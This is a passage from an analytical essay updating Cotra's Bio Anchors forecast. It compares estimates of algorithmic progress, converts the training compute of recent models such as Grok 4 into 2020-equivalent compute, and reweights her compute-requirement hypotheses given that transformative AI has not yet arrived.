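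She had two other comparisons. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Her adviser Paul Christiano summarised for her a 2013 study of six areas of computing, with halving times from 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving times. Hernandez and Brown had measured a narrow task with a clear score, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so any savings have to carry over from other tasks. Halving the cost of such a model might also take separate advances in vision, language and movement. She picked a halving time for each hypothesis and a cap on the total gain, at which progress would level off:

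| Hypothesis | Halving time | Gain per year (g) | Gain over five years | Cap on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 2.7x | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.3x | 3.2x | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.3x | 3.2x | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4x | 5.7x | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.4x | 5.7x | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4x | 5.7x | 5 OOM |

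(Her short-horizon median falls from 1e31 FLOP in 2020 to 3e29 in 2100, which is nearer 1.5 OOM than 2.)

Cotra assumed the fastest algorithmic progress, and the most room for it, under the hypotheses that require the most compute. On these assumptions, five years of better algorithms would be equivalent to less than a sixfold increase in compute under any hypothesis. She wrote that, of the four main parts of her model, she had spent the least time thinking about this one, and that she expected many readers to change it.

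### The 3x estimate

Later studies measured faster progress. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute needed for image recognition had been halving every nine months, or falling 2.5x a year. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about 3x a year, and 3x became the standard figure.

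The estimate is less reliable than its popularity suggests. Ho's review gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x after a data update. The underlying statistical model assumes that algorithms improve exponentially with time alone, so every company has equally good algorithms on any given date. Ho calls this assumption in his own paper "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill says the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

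Agreement between sources doesn't help much either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three independent estimates with halving times of six to eight months, all close to 3x a year, but argues that they measure different things. Two measure the compute used in training. The third measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because companies distil their best models into smaller ones.

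### Does this parameter explain the late date?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says he thinks the 3x figure explains most of why Cotra's median date of around 2050 now looks too late. In his comparison, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Algorithms improved 3.0x a year, compared with about 1.3x in the forecasts.

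Alexander blames Cotra's source for the error. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task, and that researchers find bigger savings on hard tasks, where more is left to improve. But Cotra also slowed the source's trend down. If she had kept Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, she would have had 1.7x a year. On a logarithmic scale, her change accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the source accounts for the rest.

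Alexander took his growth figures from an update of Davidson's model that John Crox published in February 2025. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* had added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, but he reported the gap as about 12x a year against 2.5x. The two sets of numbers are easier to compare when split into their parts:

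| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings, as Crox reports them | about 2x | about 1.2x | about 2.5x |
| Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, as Alexander reports them | about 2.8x (implied) | 1.3x | 3.6x |
| Epoch AI's measurements, as Crox uses them | 4x to 5x | 3x | about 12x |
| Epoch AI's measurements, as Alexander uses them | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x |

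The measured totals agree. Both multiply 3x for algorithms by a version of Epoch AI's trend in physical compute, and the versions differ slightly. (The 3.6x in Alexander's comparison appears twice by coincidence, once as the forecast for effective compute and once as the measured growth of physical compute alone.)

The forecasts differ more, probably because they cover different periods. Cotra forecast that spending on the largest run would rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. That is growth of a little over 2x a year, or close to 3.6x a year once cheaper chips and better algorithms are included. After 2025 her forecast has spending growing more slowly, and the same calculation gives about 2.5x a year.

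The share of the shortfall attributed to algorithms depends on the baseline. Measured on a logarithmic scale, it is about three-quarters with Alexander's numbers and a little over half with Crox's, where slow growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. Alexander's baseline fits the years to 2025 better, since Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was almost exactly right.

His evidence about dates is weaker. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also cut the model's estimate of the compute needed for full automation of the economy. The new growth rates, which cover physical compute as well as algorithms, moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034 on their own. Crox cut the compute requirement, counted with 2022 algorithms, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That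 change alone gave 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and allowing for a slowdown in spending and research delayed the date to about 2030. The growth rates therefore explain roughly half the shift, and the rest comes from a new guess about the requirement. Other forecasters have got a median near 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet by substituting inputs they found more plausible, and one of them says the weights on the hypotheses are the input that matters most.

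Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model two years after the draft. Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because she gave algorithmic progress a single value for each hypothesis instead of a probability distribution. The later estimates support this criticism, because they differ from one another by much more than Cotra's six values do.

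### A wider measure of performance

Most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so it is hard to track for long how much compute a fixed level of performance requires. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal, and closer to 100% the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

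They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, each year.

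The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and algorithmic progress of 4x a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x, because a lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must explain more of the gains. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central figure rose to 9x.

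### Catching up is cheaper than leading

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once a model has reached it. He used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For thresholds five points apart on the index, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each threshold with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to get a rate. The median across thresholds was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

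One of his checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. But it costs more to run than the bigger model because it writes far more text before answering, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Llama-based estimate, objected that the method was unreliable. The rates for individual thresholds run from 2x to 30,000x a year. When Scher included Epoch AI's less certain estimates, including the one for Grok 4, the rate for one threshold exceeded 1e16. Shah first thought that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for their ability, were causing the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16x and the average fell to 44x. Shah withdrew that claim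 but still thought the method overstates progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained towards the benchmarks or to have seen the questions, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer.

Scher and Shah ended up closer than the argument suggests. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Both predicted how little compute a model would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from a year earlier. Scher's prediction implied a saving of 20x and Shah's about 13x. Shah also agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up.

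Comparing the best models of 2025 with Cotra's bands requires an estimate of how much compute the methods of 2020 would have needed to match them. Scher's rates instead describe how little compute a later developer needs to match a result that already exists. The later developer knows that the result is possible, may know how it was done, and can train on text that the earlier model wrote. Ho's review notes that if nobody has trained a model above 1e25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match a 1e25 model but doesn't let anyone surpass it with 1e25 FLOP. Progress at the frontier could in principle also be faster than catch-up, if extra compute gains little there without new ideas, but the measurements so far show no sign of that.

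Ho's most extreme example compares two of the largest models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, on his figures, about a fifth of the compute. (The estimates quoted earlier make it nearer an eighth.) The comparison shows that xAI used far more compute than it needed. If the saving came from a month of better algorithms, the same rate would reduce compute by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, over a year.

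### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models with and without particular improvements instead of comparing models that companies had released. They found that most improvements help equally at any scale and don't help much. Together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Two changes did most of the work, and both grow more valuable as training compute increases. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which changed how developers divide a compute budget between the size of the model and the amount of text. By the researchers' reckoning, the two account for 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, at the compute levels of 2023. (A summary of the work,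 *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, has 91% at the somewhat higher level it uses for 2025.)

A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16. If the trend continues to 1e23 FLOP, the gain is over 20,000 times, or 2.2x a year. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments used only 1e18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less. Grok 4's training compute is more than three orders of magnitude above 1e23 FLOP.

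For the comparison with Cotra, the dates of the two changes matter as much as their size. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so Cotra's 2020 baseline included the gain from replacing LSTMs. A rate averaged over the 2010s and early 2020s counts that gain again. Only the rebalancing came after 2020. On this evidence alone, g since 2020 could be lower than the long-run average.

But if improvements made since 2020 grow more valuable with compute, as the Transformer did, a rate measured on small models is too low for Grok 4. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers some support for this. It sorted published improvements into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't, then tested both kinds on a small model. The compute-dependent ones did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. The most influential advances tended to be compute-dependent,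 so tests on small models would miss much of their value.

Small tests can also overstate an algorithm's benefit. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The formula's use of one multiplier for every size of model is therefore an approximation, and no published experiment has tested it anywhere near 1e26 FLOP.

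### Data and post-training

Ho doubts that architecture can explain the faster estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, their efficiency should differ by a factor of a million, yet their designs are not very different. Following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, he thinks better data explains most of the gap. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the text, choose the mixture, and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

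Distillation shows how much data can reduce training compute. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the model it learned from, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. That saving shouldn't count towards 2020-equivalent compute, because somebody had to train BERT first. Ho isn't sure data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

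Estimates based on pre-training also miss most of the gains from post-training, and companies publish too little about post-training compute to measure a trend. The available figures are rough. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning methods falls in the same range. Anthropic has used an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training, without explaining how it arrived at it.

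A one-off saving raises the average yearly rate more when the period measured is shorter. If pre-training improved 3x a year for five years and reasoning methods added a single tenfold gain in the fifth, the total would be about 2,400x, or 4.8x a year. Measuring only the fifth year would give 30x.

### From the estimates to a multiplier

Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that the number might change with the day and what he had for breakfast. He also suspects that progress sped up when reasoning methods arrived, so his 10x describes recent years better than the whole period since 2020. Small differences in g compound:

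| Source of g | Yearly gain | Stated range | Multiplier over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, by hypothesis | 1.2x to 1.4x | none | 3 to 6 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7x | none | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1e23 FLOP | 2.2x | none | 55 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 240 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), many benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x | 7,800 |
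| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x | 100,000 |
| Scher, catching up | 16x to 57x | 2x to 200x, around 20x | 1 million to 600 million |

The catch-up rates cannot have held since 2020. At 16x a year, matching GPT-3 in mid-2025 would have taken about 3e17 FLOP, which one H100 chip can do in five minutes at peak speed. Even at 10x a year, the same chip would have needed under an hour.

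The most direct check compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The newer model used about as much training compute and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Judging by how much compute earlier GPT models needed for each gain in score, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improved 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, which would make that rate too high for this purpose, and a single exam is a narrow test.

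A g of 3 to 6 fits this evidence best for the largest models of 2025, which puts the multiplier for Grok 4 between 240 and 7,800. The lower end of that range for g fits models like GPT-4 that came before reasoning methods. Values of 2 and 10 for g are harder to defend but not excluded, and they widen the multiplier's range to between 32 and 100,000. That range spans 3.5 OOM, far more than the uncertainty about how much compute xAI actually used.

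Progress at 3x a year would also exceed Cotra's caps. Five years at that rate comes to 2.4 OOM, more than she allowed the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses for the rest of the century, and five years at 6x would exceed the genome and medium-horizon caps too. But her caps apply to the compute needed for a transformative model, while every estimate higher than hers is based on scores on tests that developers can aim at. If she was right to worry that those savings carry over only partly to broader abilities, then even a g of 3 is too high.

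## Which requirement bands has adjusted training compute reached?

If better algorithms give a yearly gain, g, of 3x, the largest known training run of 2025 used about 1e29 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute. That is ten times the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis and about a hundredth of the median of her short-horizon hypothesis. The result depends heavily on g.

Multiplying by g for each year since mid-2020 turns GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP into about 4e26 if g is 3. Grok 4 came out five years after mid-2020, so its multiplier is larger:

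5e26 × 3^5 = 5e26 × 243 = 1.2e29 FLOP

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of g. The first row uses a halving time of 2.5 years, within the range Cotra assumed. The last two rows use Scher's estimates of how fast later developers catch up with an existing result.

| Yearly gain (g) | GPT-4 multiplier | GPT-4, 2020-equivalent | Grok 4 multiplier | Grok 4, 2020-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
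| 1.3x | 2.1 | 4e25 FLOP | 4 | 2e27 FLOP |
| 3x | 19 | 4e26 FLOP | 243 | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| 6x | 126 | 2.7e27 FLOP | 7,800 | 4e30 FLOP |
| 16x | 1,800 | 4e28 FLOP | 1 million | 5e32 FLOP |
| 60x | 63,000 | 1.3e30 FLOP | 780 million | 4e35 FLOP |

The table below shows how far Grok 4 is from each of Cotra's six medians, in orders of magnitude. A plus sign means that Grok 4 is above the median. The last column gives the value of g at which Grok 4 would exactly match the median.

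| Hypothesis | Median | 1.3x | 3x | 6x | 16x | 60x | g needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +4.7 | +7.6 | 1.8x |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −0.4 | +1.7 | +4.6 | 7.2x |
| Genome | 3e33 | −6.2 | −4.4 | −2.9 | −0.8 | +2.1 | 23x |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | −7.2 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −1.8 | +1.1 | 36x |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | −10.7 | −8.9 | −7.4 | −5.3 | −2.4 | 180x |
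| Evolution | 1e41 | −13.7 | −11.9 | −10.4 | −8.3 | −5.4 | 720x |

GPT-4 is below every median at rates of progress of both 3x and 6x. At 3x, the first models to pass the lifetime median are Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both from February 2025. At 6x, Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed it in December 2023. At Cotra's own rate, no model had passed any median by the end of 2025.

At 6x, Grok 4 is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median. It would still be a factor of 26 short of the 1e32 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the same hypothesis.

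### How far the choice of g moves the result

On a logarithmic scale, the conversion is a sum:

log(C2020) = log(C) + t × log(g)

Here t is the number of years since mid-2020. For Grok 4, t is 5, so doubling g adds 1.5 OOM. Grok 4 used 24 times as much physical training compute as GPT-4, a difference of 1.4 OOM. Choosing 6 instead of 3 for g therefore raises Grok 4's adjusted compute by more than its extra chips and training time do. Raising g from 2 to 10 adds 3.5 OOM, which equals the gap between the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians.

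The formula also gives every company the same multiplier on a given date, a flaw that no choice of g can fix. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4's performance, so the two should have about the same 2020-equivalent compute, but at 3x per year GPT-5 comes to 1.6e28 FLOP and Grok 4 to 1.2e29. The figures would match if OpenAI's annual rate of algorithmic improvement were about 1.5 times xAI's, for example 4.5x for OpenAI and 3x for xAI. A range of 3x to 6x would cover that difference.

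Adjusting for five years of progress may also be too much. Cotra's hypothetical 2020 researchers get two to five years to prepare, during which they would surely have found some of the improvements the field made after 2020. If what they found amounted to two years of real progress, only three years would be left to adjust for, and Grok 4 would come to 1.4e28 FLOP at 3x a year, barely past the lifetime median, or 1.1e29 at 6x. The size of this correction is unknown, but it can only lower the figures.

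For any g from 2 to 10, Grok 4 is at least 9 OOM below the evolution median, at least 6 OOM below the long-horizon median, 3 to 6 OOM below the medium-horizon median and 2 to 5 OOM below the genome median. It is above the lifetime median across the same range if the full five years count, though only by a factor of 1.6 at 2x. The short-horizon median is the only one that Grok 4 is below at some values of g and above at others. Grok 4 is almost 3 OOM below it at 2x and 0.7 OOM above it at 10x.

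### Why the catch-up rates don't belong here

The medium-horizon band runs from about 1e33 to 1e36 FLOP when only horizon length varies. Adjusted at 16x a year, Grok 4's training compute is 5e32 FLOP, just below that range but well inside the full band, which also allows for uncertainty about model size. Adjusted at 60x a year, it is 4e35 FLOP, above the median.

Both figures assume that rates measured on models from 2023 to 2025 held for five years. At 16x a year, one FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to about a million FLOP in 2020. The rates also include the compute that a model behind the frontier saves by learning from a larger one. Grok 4 was at or near the frontier when it came out, so applying the rates to it overstates the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to match it.

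For these reasons, the last two rates mark an outer limit. At those rates, Grok 4 was already in the range where Cotra thought transformative AI most likely, but still more than 2 OOM below the long-horizon median and more than 5 OOM below the evolution median.

### Passing a median and passing a band

If a hypothesis is true, its median is the level of compute that has a 50% chance of being enough. Training compute that passes this level could still fall short, because the upper half of the band lies above the median.

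Passing the median of the lifetime band settles little, because the band's standard deviation is about 5 OOM. To pass 95% of a bell curve that wide, 2020-equivalent compute would have to reach about 1e36 FLOP. At 3x, Grok 4 is above only about 60% of the band.

A run can also be deep inside a band without reaching its median. Cotra lowered the probability of requirements below 1e27 FLOP, reasoning that companies could already afford such runs, and ruled out anything below 1e23. This adjustment removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution, so at least that much must originally have been below 1e27. The band's lower tail therefore reached down to the compute of present-day runs, even without adjusting for better algorithms.

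Cotra gives no standard deviation for the three horizon hypotheses, but the spread in her inputs suggests something like 2.5 to 4 OOM. Treating each band as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale gives a rough idea of how much of it is below Grok 4:

| Hypothesis | Assumed standard deviation | Share of band below Grok 4, g = 3 | Share of band below Grok 4, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 OOM | about 60% | about 70% |
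| Short horizon | 2.5 to 4 OOM | 22 to 32% | 43 to 46% |
| Medium horizon | 2.5 to 4 OOM | 2 to 9% | 6 to 17% |
| Long horizon | 2.5 to 4 OOM | under 2% | under 4% |

Grok 4's adjusted training compute is past the middle of the lifetime band, in the lower half of the short-horizon band, and in the bottom tail of the medium-horizon band, but it has not completely passed any band.

We can check the total against Cotra's own forecast. She expected the largest run of 2030 to use about 9e27 FLOP, and ten years of algorithmic progress at her rates would multiply that by 7 to 32, depending on the hypothesis, giving 7e28 to 3e29 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute. If g is 3, Grok 4 reached that range five years early. According to Epoch AI's summary, her model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, so roughly 8% of her combined estimate, which weights all the hypotheses together,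 is below Grok 4 at that value of g. If g is 6, Grok 4 reached a level she forecast for the early to mid 2030s, and the share below it is somewhat above 10%.

### The remaining distance in years

How long the rest would take depends on how fast both physical compute and algorithms improve. There are reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly than the 5x a year that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's analysis of training times found that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5x to about 2.9x a year.

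Epoch AI finds similar growth rates for two measures of hardware. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI puts the growth of overall compute capacity at 2.6x a year.

The table below extrapolates three combinations of growth rates from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and is not a forecast. The last column estimates what the training run that reaches each median would cost in the middle case. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 and halves the price of compute every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed.

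| Hypothesis | Years at Cotra's rates (compute 1.9x, algorithms 1.3x) | Years at compute 3x, algorithms 3x | Years at compute 5x, algorithms 6x | Cost of the run in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | passed | passed | passed |
| Short horizon | 9 | 2 | 0.3 | $2.5 billion |
| Genome | 16 | 5 | 2 | $21 billion |
| Medium horizon | 18 | 6 | 3 | $51 billion |
| Long horizon | 27 | 9 | 5 | $1 trillion |
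| Evolution | 35 | 12 | 7 | $14 trillion |

A higher g shortens the wait both by moving Grok 4 closer to the median and by speeding up later growth in adjusted compute, which is why the columns differ so much.

The fastest column puts the short-horizon median in late 2025, which is earlier than known runs support, since none has used more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI's figure of about 1e26 FLOP for frontier training in mid-2026 would come to 7e28 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute if algorithms improve 3x a year, and 5e30 at 6x a year. Both are close to Grok 4's values, because an extra year of algorithmic progress roughly offsets the smaller run.

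Developers have the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 itself took. That is about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times Grok 4's total. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would yield about 1.4e28 FLOP, which exceeds the lifetime median even without an adjustment for algorithms. It is unclear whether any company would give a whole site to one run for that long.

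In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that the differences between the horizon hypotheses matter little compared with growth this fast. This holds while the growth lasts, since adjusted training compute would cover the 3.5 OOM between the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians in under four years in the middle case and about two and a half in the fastest. Cotra's weights on those two hypotheses then affect the dates less than the growth rates do.

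The argument is weaker for the higher bands, where money becomes the limit. Cotra capped spending on a single run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, now roughly $300 billion for the United States. In the middle case, the medium-horizon run fits under that cap, but the long-horizon run costs about three times the cap and the evolution run costs close to half of a year's US output. Even at the fastest rates, the long-horizon run costs nearly $400 billion. Developers could reach the long-horizon and evolution medians only if compute became cheaper, or algorithms improved, much faster than the middle case assumes, so the nine and twelve years in the table are better read as minimums.

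## What follows from reaching a band without transformative AI?

Grok 4's adjusted training compute is past the middle of the lifetime band and roughly a quarter of the way through the short-horizon band, and AI has not transformed the economy. Developers have therefore tried some of the compute levels that these hypotheses allow for, and those levels were not enough. Cotra had to decide in 2020 how far much smaller training runs should lower the two hypotheses' weights, and her method can be repeated for these larger runs.

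### The discount in the 2020 draft

Cotra's initial lifetime band reached well below the compute of models that already existed. It implied a substantial chance that a company could have trained a transformative model with less compute than AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million to train, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Plenty of companies could have afforded that, but none had trained such a model.

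Cotra calls her reasoning an "efficient markets" argument. If a few hundred million dollars had been enough to develop transformative AI, companies with reason to expect the profit would have spent the money, and investors would have bid up the prices of AI companies and everything those companies buy. The lifetime hypothesis therefore required both companies and investors to be badly wrong. She also argues that technologies usually improve gradually, whereas the lifetime hypothesis implied that machine learning could go very quickly from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions, and that world growth could jump directly from about 3% to about 30%. She expected AI to be earning more, and investors to be paying more for it, if so little compute were enough, though she doesn't think markets are always efficient or progress always smooth.

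She turned the argument into a rule. Any requirement below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP gets a probability of zero. For a requirement R between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, she removes part of the probability:

share removed = (27 − log10 R) / 4

This adjustment removes three-quarters of the probability at 1e24 FLOP, half at 1e25, a quarter at 1e26 and none above 1e27. At Cotra's 2020 prices, a 1e27 FLOP run would have cost about $10 billion, so the fact that nobody had tried one was no evidence that it would fail to produce transformative AI.

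The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra then scaled up the rest of each distribution so that its probabilities again added up to 100%, and treated the lost share as evidence against the whole hypothesis. She accounted for this by judgement, not calculation, when she chose the weights. She describes the loss for the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, although removing 30% cuts a weight only by a factor of 1.4.

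### The same test with the runs of 2025

Suppose that a share F of a hypothesis's band is below the compute that developers have already used. If the true requirement is in that part of the band, the compute for transformative AI was available, and we might expect to have seen the result by now. Call the probability of that s. If the requirement is higher, we would certainly have seen nothing. The probability of seeing no transformative AI under the hypothesis is then F × (1 − s) + (1 − F), which simplifies to 1 − s × F. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by that probability:

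new weight = old weight × (1 − s × F)

Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 100% again. The absence of transformative AI rules out every compute level developers have passed if s is 1, and is no evidence if s is 0.

The example below sets F to 0.6 for the lifetime hypothesis, 0.25 for short horizons and 0 for the rest. These values are illustrative, but close to Grok 4's if algorithms have improved 3x a year.

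| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | F | New weight, s = 1 | New weight, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 0.6 | 2% | 4% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 0.25 | 16% | 19% |
| Genome | 10% | 0 | 11% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 0 | 33% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 0 | 16% | 15% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0 | 11% | 10% |
| None of them | 10% | 0 | 11% | 10% |

Cotra's distribution gave only an 8% chance that Grok 4's compute would be enough for transformative AI, so the new weights add up to 92% before rescaling. Because she expected to see no transformative AI at this point, seeing none can't change her view much, even if it fully rules out the compute levels reached so far.

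The value of F for the lifetime anchor is also somewhat too high. Cotra's 5% weight already includes the 2020 discount, so F should measure only the part of the band left after it. Without the discount, about 66% of a bell curve centred on 1e27 FLOP would be below Grok 4. She had already removed 30 of those percentage points, so 36 of the remaining 70 are below Grok 4, which makes F about 0.5. The lifetime weight then falls to 2.7% instead of 2.2%.

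The test changes the bands more than the weights. With s at 1, the surviving part of the lifetime band has a median of roughly 1e32 FLOP, five OOM above its original centre of 1e27. That is as much computation as a hundred million human brains perform between birth and age 32, so the analogy between training a model and raising a child barely applies. The surviving short-horizon band also has a median near 1e32, only about one OOM above its original centre.

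### Higher requirements and earlier dates

The absence of transformative AI moves weight towards the hypotheses that need more compute. In the example, the combined weight on the medium-horizon hypothesis and those above it rises from 65% to 71%. Faster algorithmic progress strengthens the effect, because developers would already have used more 2020-equivalent compute without success. If algorithms improved 6x a year, F would be about 0.7 for the lifetime hypothesis, 0.45 for short horizons and perhaps 0.1 for the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses. With s at 1, the short-horizon weight would then fall to 13%.

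Most forecasters now expect transformative AI earlier than they used to. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Forecasters can move their dates earlier without believing that transformative AI needs less compute than Cotra thought, though some people do believe that, usually because of what current models can do.

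If each band is a bell curve, applying the test at full strength raises the median of Cotra's combined distribution by a little under half an OOM. Adjusted compute would make up the difference in about a year at her post-2025 growth rates, or in under six months if chips and algorithms each contribute 3x a year. If algorithms improved 3x a year up to 2025, switching from her rates to these faster ones after 2025 cuts the wait for the medium-horizon median from about 14 years to 6. Someone can therefore accept that the requirement is probably higher than it looked in 2020 and still expect developers to meet it much sooner.

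### Has transformative AI arrived?

The test applies only if transformative AI is still absent, and in October 2026 it is. World output is growing at about 3% a year, the rate Cotra started from, well below the 20 to 30% that would count as transformative. Growth that fast would add roughly the output of the United States every year and would be obvious in quarterly statistics, even if economists disagreed about its cause.

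AI is nonetheless a far bigger business than it was in 2020, which weakens part of the original argument. Cotra counted the low market value of AI companies as evidence against small requirements. Investors now value those companies much more highly, so their market value no longer counts against small requirements as it did. It isn't strong evidence for small requirements either, because she expected models trained with short horizons to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. High valuations would make sense if that happened, even without anything like tenfold growth.

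Employment figures would be a poor test of whether transformative AI has arrived. Cotra points out that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little or no long-term effect on the share of people who are employable. Automating a given percentage of today's work should likewise reduce employment by much less than that percentage, because new technology also creates work. Her definition of transformative AI depends on economic output, whose growth hasn't accelerated sharply.

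### How strong the evidence is

Slow growth shows that the economic effect is missing, but someone may already have a model capable of producing it after a few years of use. Cotra's requirements are for training the model, and growth would come later, once businesses had bought it, adapted to it and run many copies. In a 2022 revision of Cotra's model, Hobbhahn guessed that it could take up to four years after the compute became available to engineer and train such a model and feel its full economic impact.

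If every delay from zero to four years is equally likely, s depends on the age of the run. Grok 4 came out 15 months ago, so its s is about 0.3. GPT-4 came out three and a half years ago, so its s is about 0.9. The evidence is therefore strong against requirements that GPT-4 had already met, but weak against those that only the largest runs of 2025 have met. Averaged over everything below Grok 4, s is about 0.7 for both the lifetime and the short-horizon hypotheses. The lifetime hypothesis would then have a weight of about 3%, and the short-horizon hypothesis about 17.5%.

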